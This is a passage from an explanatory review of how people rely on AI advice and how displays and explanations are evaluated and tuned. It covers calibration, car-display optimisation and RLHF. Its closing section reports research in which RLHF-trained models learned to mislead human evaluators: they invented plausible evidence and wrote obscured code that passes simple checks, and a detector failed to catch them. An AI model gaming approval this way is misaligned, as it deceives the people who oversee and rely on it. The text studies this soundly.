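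Asking people to answer before they see the AI's output might itself change their behaviour, since they may defend an answer they have just given. It also differs from ordinary use, where the AI's output is often on the screen from the start. Fogliato and colleagues compared the two arrangements by having people predict whether defendants would be rearrested. They found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered first and people who saw the AI's prediction straight away, according to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024). This result is reassuring but covers only one task, so a test can include both arrangements if there is doubt.

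### Confidence

Researchers can learn more by asking people how likely each output is to be right than by asking them only to accept or reject it. A person's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the outputs they rate as 80% likely to be right are right.

As with trust, good calibration does not require knowing which outputs are wrong. People get a better Brier score both for being well calibrated and for telling right outputs from wrong ones. The score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability that an output is right and o is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Paying people more for lower scores encourages honesty, because they get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

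In the invented example, someone who says "70%" for all 100 answers scores 0.21. A reviewer who gives one probability for every accepted answer and another for every rejected one, both perfectly calibrated, scores 0.18 with the plain display, 0.20 with the persuasive one and 0.13 with the informative one. If the persuasive display also makes the reviewer 95% sure of every answer they accept, the score worsens to 0.24, so they would have done better to say "70%" throughout.

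### Doing better than either alone

Many researchers want more from a display than an improvement over no explanation. They look for complementary performance, in which a person with AI advice is more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone:

P(person with AI) > max(P(person), P(AI))

Schemmer and colleagues even define appropriate reliance this way. Their participants did not achieve it, since their accuracy was not significantly different with and without advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) concludes from a wider set of studies that explanations rarely produce complementary performance.

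The standard can show when a person adds nothing to the AI's accuracy, but it can't replace a comparison group that sees no explanations. The invented reviewer makes 72 correct judgements with the persuasive display, compared with the AI's 70. If the reviewer alone would get fewer than 72 right, the persuasive display meets the standard, even though the reviewer does better with the plain display.

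Berger and colleagues add a comparison that many studies leave out. A person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's answer, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie, also without AI advice. In all ten datasets, this procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It takes more of people's time, because 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person. It also did worse than AI advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons, all on a task where people alone were right only 51% of the time. A designer whose new display raises accuracy by two points should still know whether this procedure would have raised it more.

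### What an ideal user could gain

Suppose people using a display are right 74% of the time. How good that is depends on the best anyone could have done with the same information. Jessica Hullman, Ziyang Guo and colleagues estimate this by calculating the performance of an ideal user, who knows how every piece of information on the screen relates to the truth and always makes the best decision.

The calculation rests on the value of information, which *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with an umbrella. Being caught in the rain without one is a loss of 100, and carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 50. If the chance of rain is 40%, a person with no forecast should take the umbrella, for an average loss of 30. A perfect forecast would reduce the loss to 0, so it is worth 30. A forecast that only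 ever gave a chance of 35% or 45% would be worth nothing, because taking the umbrella is the better choice whenever the chance exceeds one in three. Information has value only if it can change a decision for the better. People often get less than the full value because, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out, they may misread the information or give it too much or too little weight.

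The 2024 framework by Guo and colleagues applies the idea to AI advice. It compares four scores:

- the baseline: the better of always following the AI and always following the person's own answer;
- the benchmark: what an ideal user would score by choosing between the two answers case by case;
- actual performance;
- the score of an ideal user who has to follow the AI as often as the real person did, but may choose the cases.

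The gap between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that anyone could gain from combining the two answers. The last score divides the real person's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues express both losses as fractions of this maximum gain.

A similar calculation works for the invented reviewer. If we generously assume that an ideal user could spot every wrong answer from what is on the screen, that user would make 100 correct judgements. Accepting all 100 answers gives 70, so the possible gain is 30. With the persuasive display, the reviewer accepts 90 answers. Even an ideal user who had to accept 90 would accept 20 wrong ones and make only 80 correct judgements.

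| Display | Correct judgements | Ideal user with the same number of acceptances | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 74 | 98 | 2 | 24 |
| Persuasive | 72 | 80 | 20 | 8 |
| Informative | 84 | 96 | 4 | 12 |

The losses here are counts out of 30 judgements. With the plain display, nearly all the loss comes from misjudging which answers to accept, so urging the reviewer to accept fewer would achieve little. With the persuasive display, most of it comes from accepting too many. The persuasive display also has the smallest discrimination loss despite having the lowest d′, because a reviewer who rejects only ten answers can make few mistakes about which ones to reject. Discrimination loss is therefore not a substitute for d′, and a small discrimination loss is a good sign only if reliance loss is also small.

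This division changed the interpretation of a well-known result. Bansal and colleagues had found no overall benefit from explanations and suspected overreliance. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law-school admission questions from that study, they found that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this made their decisions only slightly worse. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. If the reanalysis is right, making people more sceptical in general would barely have improved their decisions, and designers should have tried to show when the AI was likely to fail.

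Another reanalysis found that an experiment by Lai and Tan could not show much about complementary performance. Participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 87% of the time, while people alone were right 51% of the time. Even an ideal user would have gained very little by combining the AI's answers with the unaided human ones. Researchers can detect this problem before recruiting anyone for the main experiment if they have some unaided human answers.

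These estimates depend on knowing how the information relates to the truth, which is difficult when every case is a different text. Treating each text as unique overstates how well an ideal user would perform, because that user in effect knows the answers. Grouping similar texts gives a more conservative estimate. Guo and colleagues treated each text as unique in their main analysis and say that grouping similar texts supported the same conclusions.

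Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation has no value to an ideal user who already has the AI's answer and the inputs behind it. The software produces the explanation from that answer and those inputs, so the explanation can't add any information about the truth. Explanations can still help real people, who overlook things and run out of time, by making them better at using information they already have. The value of that information limits how much an explanation can help. The proof doesn't cover explanations that reveal something the user could not otherwise see, such as a document that only the AI had read.

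In an example about using chest X-rays to decide whether to do a biopsy, Guo and colleagues estimated that an ideal user could improve on the best fixed decision by about 25%, which is enough to make an explanation worth testing. After this estimate, they recommend checking how much of the gain people already achieve unaided, then running a randomised experiment to measure what the explanation adds.

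### Letting people say "I don't know"

A test that forces people to accept or reject every output can't show whether a display leads them to decide when they should have withheld judgement. In many jobs, a reviewer who is unsure can ask a colleague or look for more evidence, so good judgement includes being willing to wait before deciding.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of them wrong. In the first four experiments, some participants could ask for the AI's answer. In the fifth, it appeared automatically.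 In three of the experiments, the researchers paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for "I don't know".

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
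| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | Yes | 39% | 7% |

The second experiment also asked people how confident they were, from 0 to 100. Without payment, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. With payment, it was 37.7 and 73.5. People without AI were quite well calibrated on average. For example, the unpaid group's confidence of 29.6 was close to the 28% of questions they got right. The unpaid group with AI was much more confident but got only 10% right.

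In the second experiment, payment raised the share of right answers among people with AI from 10% to 17%, and they asked for advice slightly less often. But about 81% of their answers were still wrong, so they lost roughly 6 cents per question on average, while people without AI lost about 1 cent. Both groups would have done better by saying "I don't know" every time.

The advice was nearly always wrong, so following it can't have been an efficient use of a good tool. People also answered more questions with AI but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some right answers as well as some "I don't know" answers. This is good evidence that a ready answer can stop people from saying "I don't know" when they cannot answer a question themselves.

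The size of the fall in accuracy depends on the questions and the model, so the experiments do not show that AI advice makes people less accurate in general. Readers could easily get that impression from the headline of a news report by Constantin (2026), *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. Participants didn't know that the advice was bad, and someone whose usual assistant is right nine times in ten has a reason to use its answer instead of saying "I don't know".

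The experiments also cannot separate discrimination from acceptance bias. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. But almost none of the advice was right, so there is no useful rate of accepting right advice (H) to compare with the rate of accepting wrong advice (F). People might have accepted right advice far more readily than wrong advice, or just as readily. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test advice that is usually right. A version with half the advice right would fill both gaps.

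When people can abstain, researchers need to report how many outputs they judged as well as their accuracy, since anyone can look accurate by answering only the easiest questions. The payment also has to match the real stakes. If a correct judgement earns a and a wrong one loses b, answering raises expected earnings only when the chance of being right exceeds b / (a + b). The 10-cent rule sets that threshold at 50%. If a mistake does five times as much harm as a correct judgement does good, people should answer only when they are more than 83% sure.

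## Tuning a display with users' ratings

Testing whether one version of a display improves people's judgement can take hundreds of judgements, but a person can rate it in about a minute. Ratings therefore make it practical to try many versions, and an algorithm can use them to choose the next one.

Much of the recent work of this kind concerns vehicles. Researchers have tuned what passengers of automated cars see on the windshield and how the cars signal to pedestrians. *Fly Away* (Meinhardt, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to displays in air taxis, and *ProVoice* (Susak, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to in-car voice assistants that speak unprompted.

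### How the algorithm chooses a design

Researchers call the method multi-objective Bayesian optimisation, because it works on several scores at once. Chan, Dudley and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Designing Interaction Techniques*, recommend it for problems where nobody knows in advance how a design's settings affect the people who use it. It goes as follows:

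1. The designers list the parameters that may vary, such as the size of an icon, and set a range for each.
2. A person tries a few designs spread across those ranges and rates each one.
3. For each kind of rating, the software fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the person's rating of any untried design and gives the uncertainty of that prediction.
4. An acquisition rule turns the predictions for each untried design into a single number, and the software shows the person the design with the highest number.
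5. The person rates that design, the software refits the models, and steps 4 and 5 repeat.

A Gaussian process assumes that designs with similar settings get similar ratings. Suppose we rescale the ratings to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the person has rated one design, at 1. If the model's correlation between that design and a new one is 0.8, it predicts a rating of 0.8 for the new one, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. If the correlation is only 0.2, the prediction is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.98, which is almost as uncertain as having no rating at all. This calculation treats the rating as exact, but in practice the model also allows for noise, since people don't always give the same design the same rating.

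When designs are rated on several scores, usually no single design is best on all of them. Users may trust one display more but find another easier to read. The algorithm therefore searches for the Pareto front, the set of designs that no other design beats. One design beats another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one.

The software measures how good a front is by calculating its hypervolume. With two scores, this is the area the designs cover. Suppose both scores run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Design A gets 0.6 and 0.8, so it covers a rectangle of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Design B gets 0.8 and 0.5 and covers 0.40. The rectangles overlap by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so together they cover 0.48 + 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.58. Add design C, with 0.7 on both scores. It doesn't beat A or B on both scores, but it fills part of the gap between them, an extra 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the hypervolume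 rises to 0.60. With six scores, the calculation is the same in six dimensions.

The usual acquisition rule picks the design with the largest expected gain in hypervolume. Suppose that only A and B are on the front, and that the model is certain C would get 0.7 on both scores, for an expected gain of 0.02. Design D is equally likely to get 0.9 on both scores or 0.5 on both. The first outcome would raise the hypervolume from 0.58 to 0.81, a gain of 0.23, and the second would leave it unchanged. D's expected gain is therefore 0.115, so the rule picks D, even though C and D have the same average prediction. This keeps the algorithm exploring instead of testing only small variations on the first decent design.

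### OptiCarVis

*OptiCarVis* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) used the method to tune an augmented-reality windshield in a simulated self-driving car. The display could colour the vehicles, pedestrians and signs the car had detected, put an icon above each pedestrian to show whether the car expected them to cross, and draw the predicted paths of other vehicles and the car's own planned path. It could also outline cars hidden behind buildings, use blue spheres to mark areas where outside sensors were helping, and show the speed, time and destination. The display had 16 parameters, made up of seven on/off switches and nine settings for size and transparency.

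The 117 participants, all US residents, took part online in six groups. One group saw no display, another saw the average of designs by eight experts, and a third adjusted the 16 parameters themselves. The other three groups worked with the optimiser, which started from random designs, the expert average or the participant's own design. They repeated the same 33-second ride, up to 15 times if the optimiser started from random designs and up to 10 times otherwise, and rated a new design after each ride. All six groups finished with a three-minute ride on a longer route.

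After each ride people answered 14 questions, which gave six scores: trust, predictability, perceived safety, acceptance, visual appeal and mental effort. The optimised designs did better than the expert one on four of them:

| Display | Trust (1 to 5) | Predictability (1 to 5) | Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | Mental effort (1 to 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert average | 3.04 | 3.10 | −0.25 | 9.76 |
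| Optimised from a random start | 3.94 | 4.03 | 1.32 | 6.71 |
| Optimised from the expert average | 3.95 | 3.84 | 0.95 | 6.12 |

All these differences from the expert design are statistically significant. People who made their own design gave an average safety rating of −0.70 and did not feel safer than those who saw the experts' design. Acceptance and visual appeal did not differ significantly between groups, although the paper's abstract lists acceptance among the improvements. Compared with no display, the optimised designs scored significantly better only on predictability.

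We think the win over the expert design is weaker evidence than it looks. That design was the average of eight people's settings, not one that any expert chose. All eight found it acceptable, but it scored about the same on predictability as an empty windshield (3.10 against 3.08).

The comparison is also statistically biased in favour of the optimiser. For the optimised groups, Jansen and colleagues used the ratings of every design on each participant's Pareto front, and a design gets onto the front by having good ratings. The other groups rated one design once. If a person found 15 designs equally good and their ratings varied only at random, their highest trust rating would still be about 1.7 standard deviations above their average. The bias in the study is probably smaller than that, because a design can reach a front based on six scores without having the highest trust rating. The significance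 tests also treat several ratings from one person as if they came from different people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. A fairer comparison would have people rate their chosen design and the expert design again on a new ride.

Finally, people in the optimised groups had ridden in the car many more times. Someone who has taken the same ride 15 times will probably find the car more predictable whatever the windshield shows. Predictability is also the only score on which the optimised displays clearly beat no display. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge the extra exposure but argue that the new route at the end and the constantly changing designs reduced its effect. That may be partly true, but the Pareto fronts include ratings from the repeated rides.

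### Signals to pedestrians

Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving External Communication of Automated Vehicles Using Bayesian Optimization*, tuned the signal that shows pedestrians an automated car is stopping. In virtual reality, 37 people, nearly all of them students, crossed the same two-lane road 20 times. Nine parameters controlled the colour, opacity, flashing, size and position of a light panel on the front of the car, and the loudness of a voice that said "Stopping". Everyone saw the same five designs first, and the optimiser chose the other 15. It used much the same ratings as OptiCarVis and one measure of behaviour, the time until the person started to cross.

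The ratings rose only slightly. Colley and colleagues report that perceived safety increased over the rounds, while mental demand and crossing time fell. Trust, predictability and acceptance rose more weakly, and visual appeal stayed roughly constant. Trend lines for the seven-point ratings of the signal rise by 0.01 to 0.02 points per round, or less than half a point over all 20 rounds. The round number explains at most about 2% of the variation in these ratings.

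Even the clearer gains could come from practice, since every participant used the optimiser and there was no comparison group. Colley and colleagues say that growing familiarity most likely contributed to the rise in perceived safety. They still take the high ratings as support for giving cars such signals. But those ratings, too, come only from the 166 designs on the Pareto front, out of the 720 that participants rated. We would want to see the same people cross without a signal before drawing that conclusion.

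Measuring behaviour is useful because it did not always agree with the ratings. Across all rounds, the time people took to start crossing did not correlate with how safe they felt. With the designs on the front, women felt less safe than men (1.53 against 2.10) but started to cross about a second earlier.

It is less clear that the optimiser should have rewarded people for crossing sooner. Pedestrians will set off sooner if they understand that the car is stopping, but also if they have become careless. The automated cars in the simulation always stopped for the pedestrian, so setting off early because of their signal was never a mistake. However, the cars in the far lane had human drivers and did not stop. One participant called the spoken "Stopping" a good reminder to cross the road, although the message meant only that the automated car was stopping.

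### Three days of tuning

*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* reports a study in which 74 people used the OptiCarVis display on three days. Day one reused the procedure and results of the original experiment, so the two studies are not independent evidence. The researchers then randomly divided everyone who had a display into two groups. One group kept the same design, while the optimiser updated the other group's designs once more each day, including for people who had started with the expert design or their own. On days two and three, everyone took the three-minute ride once, and those who had no display on day one still had none.

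Over the three days as a whole, people in the continued group reported significantly more trust, higher perceived safety and less mental effort. Their average ratings changed as follows:

| Rating | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | When most of the change came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental effort (1 to 20) | 7.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 | Early |
| Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | Early |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.9 | 6.4 | 6.6 | Early |
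| Trust (1 to 5) | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.7 | Steady |
| Predictability (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.7 | Steady |
| Visual appeal (1 to 7) | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.2 | Steady |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 5.8 | 6.1 | 6.4 | Steady |

The overall difference between the groups includes day one, before their treatment differed, so a better test of continued optimisation is whether the gap between them widened. It did for perceived safety and mental effort, though the evidence is modest (for perceived safety, p = 0.044). For trust and predictability, the widening was not statistically significant. Mental effort was already lower on day one in the group that later had more optimisation, so chance differences between the people in the two groups may explain some of the overall difference.

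The researchers describe the early gains as novelty-like and attribute part of the benefit to repeated exposure. Familiarity with the ride can't fully explain the gain in perceived safety, because perceived safety stayed almost level in the frozen group. But the continued group's display also changed from day to day, and people may have liked the change itself. Ratings of usefulness and visual appeal fell in the frozen group, as they might if people were getting bored. A third group whose display changed at random each day would have shown whether the optimiser did more than provide variety.

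The researchers state that all their outcomes were subjective. They did not measure actual safety, situation awareness (how well people know what is going on around the car) or take-over performance (how well people take control when they have to). They still conclude that the method improves comprehension. Their evidence is the predictability questionnaire, in which people report whether they understood the car.

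### The case for the method

Despite these problems, the method has advantages. A designer could not test every possible windshield display. With just five levels for each of the nine size and transparency settings, there are 5⁹ combinations, or nearly two million, before counting the on/off switches. An ordinary experiment compares a handful of these to find which does best on average.

People also want different things. In OptiCarVis, most of the optimised designs omitted the speed and destination, but some participants' designs included them. In the three-day study, people's final designs still varied considerably, although the records of the settings were incomplete.

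People who set the display themselves may not know what they will like. Participants who designed their own windshield tended to switch everything on, perhaps out of curiosity, as Jansen and colleagues suggest. The optimiser instead works from people's ratings of designs they have used. When it started from the expert design, it achieved about 95% of its day-one gain in hypervolume within about seven ratings. A manufacturer could run the software in every car without involving a designer each time.

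The scores given to the optimiser don't have to be opinions. Chan and colleagues used the same kind of optimiser to tune a way of touching distant objects in virtual reality, with measured speed and accuracy as the two objectives. Of the 40 novice designers given the task, the half who had the optimiser explored more of the possible designs and arrived at ones with smaller errors. The quality of the result depends on what the designers decide to measure, and a later section covers adding accuracy of judgement to the objectives.

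### What high ratings can reward

The optimised windshields in OptiCarVis tended to have many elements switched off, especially when the optimiser started from random designs. Random designs leave about half the elements off, so users' preferences don't fully explain this pattern. But it does fit some comments from participants. One felt more comfortable when they could not see much of what the car was "thinking", and another felt overwhelmed when people, vehicles and signs were all highlighted.

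Removing clutter may well improve the display. A passenger who can see the road through the windshield may notice more than one who is trying to follow a dozen coloured lines. But hiding a warning can raise the same scores, because it gives the passenger one less reason to feel uneasy. The optimiser could, for example, switch off the pedestrian icon, which turned yellow when the car was unsure what someone would do.

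Earlier experiments suggest this worry is realistic. When Helldin and colleagues showed drivers how uncertain an automated system was, the drivers took control sooner but trusted the automation less. An optimiser that maximised trust would tend to remove such a display. Beller and colleagues found that a simple face-like symbol for uncertainty raised both trust and situation awareness, so the two do not always conflict. An optimiser with only trust ratings cannot distinguish these cases. It also would not favour keeping an element that improves awareness without affecting the ratings, as the overlay of detected objects did in earlier work.

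Using several ratings doesn't solve this if the same change raises all of them. If design A's earlier scores of 0.6 and 0.8 were for trust and perceived safety, a more candid version that shows the car's uncertainty might get 0.55 and 0.75. Design A beats it on both scores, so the candid version adds nothing to the hypervolume and does not appear on the Pareto front. A designer who looks only at the front would never see it as an option, however much it helped people notice the car's mistakes.

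The ratings are often correlated. In the pedestrian study, trust correlated with predictability at 0.65, and acceptance with visual appeal at 0.71. Colley and colleagues sensibly suggest dropping one rating from each pair to shorten the questionnaire. The correlations also mean that a long list of objectives may reflect only a few separate opinions.

In OptiCarVis, the display never made a mistake. It always highlighted every relevant object, although the instructions implied that the car might misjudge a situation. There were therefore no errors that one design could have revealed and another hidden. Participants also could not intervene in the driving, so they may have needed only comfort from the display. The same procedure would be much riskier for a driver who may have to take over, or for someone whose job is to check the system's output.

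### The people doing the rating

Participants answered 14 questions after each of 15 rides, giving 210 answers about the same 33 seconds of driving. In the pedestrian study, they answered much the same questions after each of 20 crossings, giving about 280 answers. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that frequent questions tire people and make their answers less accurate. This could considerably affect the optimiser, because it chooses later designs using ratings from people who are becoming less careful. Jansen and colleagues suggest replacing the questions with signals such as heart rate or signs of emotion, but these would still measure only comfort.

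People may also give the answers they think researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Jansen and colleagues did not tell participants that an algorithm was using their ratings, which should have reduced this effect. Still, anyone who sees the display change after every questionnaire could guess that the researchers hope it is getting better. Jansen and colleagues cite the Hawthorne effect to suggest that people give more genuine feedback when they know they are being watched. We draw the opposite lesson, since the term usually refers to people changing their behaviour because someone is watching.

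Ratings also cannot register improvement beyond the top of the scale. In OptiCarVis, 12 people, about a fifth of those who worked with the optimiser, gave a design the best possible score on every measure, at which point the software stopped. Jansen and colleagues take this as a sign that the optimiser finds good designs quickly. Carelessness does not obviously explain these results, because a perfect result required low marks on some questions and high marks on others. But a perfect result puts the hypervolume at its maximum, so the ratings cannot show whether another display would have been better. By day three of the later study, average trust was 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to detect further improvement.

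In the experiment by Chan and colleagues, designers who used the optimiser reported less mental effort, but they also felt less creative, less in control and less ownership of the result. Chan and colleagues conclude that the method suits novices when a sense of control is not critical. Designers who feel less creativity, control and ownership might also be less inclined to ask why the optimiser removed something, though the experiment did not test that.

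The evidence on ordinary users is harder to interpret. In OptiCarVis, people who rated designs for the optimiser felt about as much control as people who adjusted the settings by hand, even though nobody had told them that their ratings were steering the process. Pedestrians rated their control at 5.81 out of 7 on average, yet one said they had not realised they were controlling the design. Their answers about control seem to reflect general satisfaction as well. In the three-day study, people felt more control and ownership when optimisation continued, but only about 15 answered those questions in full.

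### Interviews instead of ratings

An optimiser can only adjust the parameters its designers give it. In written comments, some OptiCarVis participants asked for turn signals or warning sounds, which were not among the 16 parameters. Others were puzzled that the blue spheres had disappeared. The algorithm used only the numerical ratings, not these comments. Designers who talk to users can learn what is missing and why something is confusing.

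In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) used interviews to design explanations for a system that detects fake product reviews. Ten participants read genuine and fake reviews and thought aloud as they judged them. They tended to trust short reviews in plain language that mentioned both good and bad points. Long, polished descriptions, repeated recommendations and contradictions made them suspicious.

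The researchers wrote these cues into a prompt for ChatGPT, which classified each review and explained the classification in terms of what a person would notice. They used another prompt to turn the result into a short text for shoppers, requesting a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language".

Another 166 people then compared these texts with a more traditional explanation that highlighted influential words in the review. They looked at six reviews, for at least two minutes each, and rated the two explanations against each other from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (text much better). On average, they preferred the text on every measure, with scores of 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust, 1.20 for help with the decision and 1.04 for persuasiveness. Many participants found the highlighted words arbitrary, and one asked for a short note beside each highlight saying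 why it mattered. Some found the text wordy. Several suggested combining the two formats, which ratings alone would not have revealed.

These are large differences, and we have little doubt that people preferred the text. But we don't know whether it helped them spot fake reviews, because Naveed and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of people's judgements. ChatGPT had also classified all six reviews correctly, so a convincing explanation always supported the right answer. The researchers call for future work on decision accuracy and warn that persuasive explanations may lack substance.

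Most of the ratings overlapped heavily. Satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, and trust correlated with help for the decision at about 0.96. Participants seem to have formed one overall opinion of each explanation and repeated it across several ratings. Only mental effort was clearly distinct. An optimiser given all six scores would therefore have perhaps two distinct objectives.

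A more basic difficulty is that the cues came from people who may not be good at the task, since unaided participants in Lai and Tan's experiment were right only about half the time. Some interviewees admitted to mistakes, including one who had believed a fake review because its plain, repetitive wording did not look like something anyone would pay for. Naveed and colleagues did not check which cues distinguish fake reviews from genuine ones, and they did not intend the explanation to reproduce how the AI had reached its verdict. An explanation built this way will sound sensible to people who share the interviewees' beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true.

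One of the six explanations shows how this can happen. It correctly called a toy review fake, but partly on the grounds that buying the toy as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son was a contradiction. A parent with two children could easily buy the same toy twice.

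## Training explanations on human approval

The optimiser in OptiCarVis had 16 settings to adjust. A company that trains a chatbot on human feedback can change every word the chatbot writes, including the reasons it gives for its answers. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. The chatbot writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
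2. The developer trains a reward model, a second model that scores answers, to predict which answers people pick.
3. The chatbot writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the chatbot so that it writes high-scoring answers more often.

The reward model replaces people in the last step because nobody could afford to have people read that many answers.

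### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians also use to rank chess players from the results of their games:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that people will pick each answer half the time. If one answer scores 1 point higher, the formula predicts that people will pick it 73% of the time, and a 2-point lead raises this to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data work similarly, except that the reward model predicts the chance of a thumbs-up from the score of a single answer.

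The formula contains no term for whether an answer is right, so right answers score higher only to the extent that people prefer them. People also prefer other qualities in an answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, sycophantic or wordy.

In the last step, the developer usually maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot. If β is the size of that penalty, the ideal result has a simple form:

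new odds of A against B = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Suppose a chatbot answers a hard question correctly in plain words 75% of the time, and otherwise gives a wrong answer with an impressive statistic. Raters can't check either answer, and 60% of them prefer the one with the statistic. The wrong answer therefore scores higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. With β at 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 58, so the chatbot gives it about 95% of the time. Real training usually stops well short of that optimum, but it shifts the chatbot in the same direction, even when raters only slightly prefer the wrong answer.

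### Two ways to earn approval

The hit rate and false-alarm rate from the section on testing show what a developer rewards by rewarding approval. If a share p of the answers is right, and raters accept right answers at rate H and wrong ones at rate F, then:

approval = p × H + (1 − p) × F

With the plain display, the AI was right 70% of the time (p), and the invented reviewer accepted 80% of its right answers (H) and 40% of its wrong ones (F), so approval was 68%. If the AI gets another 10 answers in 100 right, approval rises by only 4 points, because the reviewer accepts eight of those ten but would have accepted four of them when they were wrong. If the AI instead makes all its answers more convincing, so that H and F both rise by 10 points, approval also rises by 10 points.

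Approval equals accuracy for a rater who never makes a mistake, but if a rater accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the model can raise approval only by being more convincing. Most raters fall somewhere in between, so whether training mainly makes the model more accurate or more persuasive depends on which is easier to improve. On questions the model can't answer, training may only make it more persuasive.

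### Testing people before and after training

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens under ordinary training, with no instruction to deceive. They used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, the model wrote a Python program. The program counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests, 34 on average.

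Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned from people's judgements of arguments for answers to reading questions, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, they lacked enough human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this stand-in after finding in a pilot study that people mostly check programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

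People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 readers had the passage and three minutes per question. The ten programmers, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. All participants earned more for correct judgements.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Wrong judgements | Wrong outputs accepted |
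|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be due to harder questions.

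The figures also suggest that most of the extra approvals went to wrong outputs. Accepting one more wrong output adds one approval and one error, while accepting one more right output adds an approval and removes an error. In programming, approval and errors rose by almost exactly the same amount, so if correctness stayed constant, nearly all the extra approvals were of wrong programs. The same calculation for Chatbot Arena assigns about 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise in approval to wrong answers. With the reward model for arguments, people accepted more wrong answers (10.8 points) and fewer right ones (4.8 points). People had become worse at telling right from wrong, not just more willing to accept, and in the last case their accuracy was below chance.

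### What the training changed in the text

Before training, the reading model's errors were often easy to spot. It would begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, or invent evidence unrelated to the question. After training, it still invented evidence, but the evidence looked relevant. It also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, argued consistently, and made subtler errors about cause and effect.

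The programs became harder to read. Wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers relied on running tests instead of following the code. The programs also had fewer of the obvious slips that reviewers look for first. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the problem's tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3%. But the original model's program failed the first test its reviewer wrote, and the trained model's program passed every test its reviewer tried.

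Some of this follows directly from the reward. Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing simple tests, and it learned to pass them. They did not reward it for passing the reviewers' own tests, which it never saw in training. The simple tests were a good stand-in for the reviewers' verdicts, correlating with them at 0.59, almost as well as two reviewers' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

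Wen and colleagues tried to catch misleading outputs with a detector that examines a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but little better than guessing on programs from the model trained with the simple tests.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

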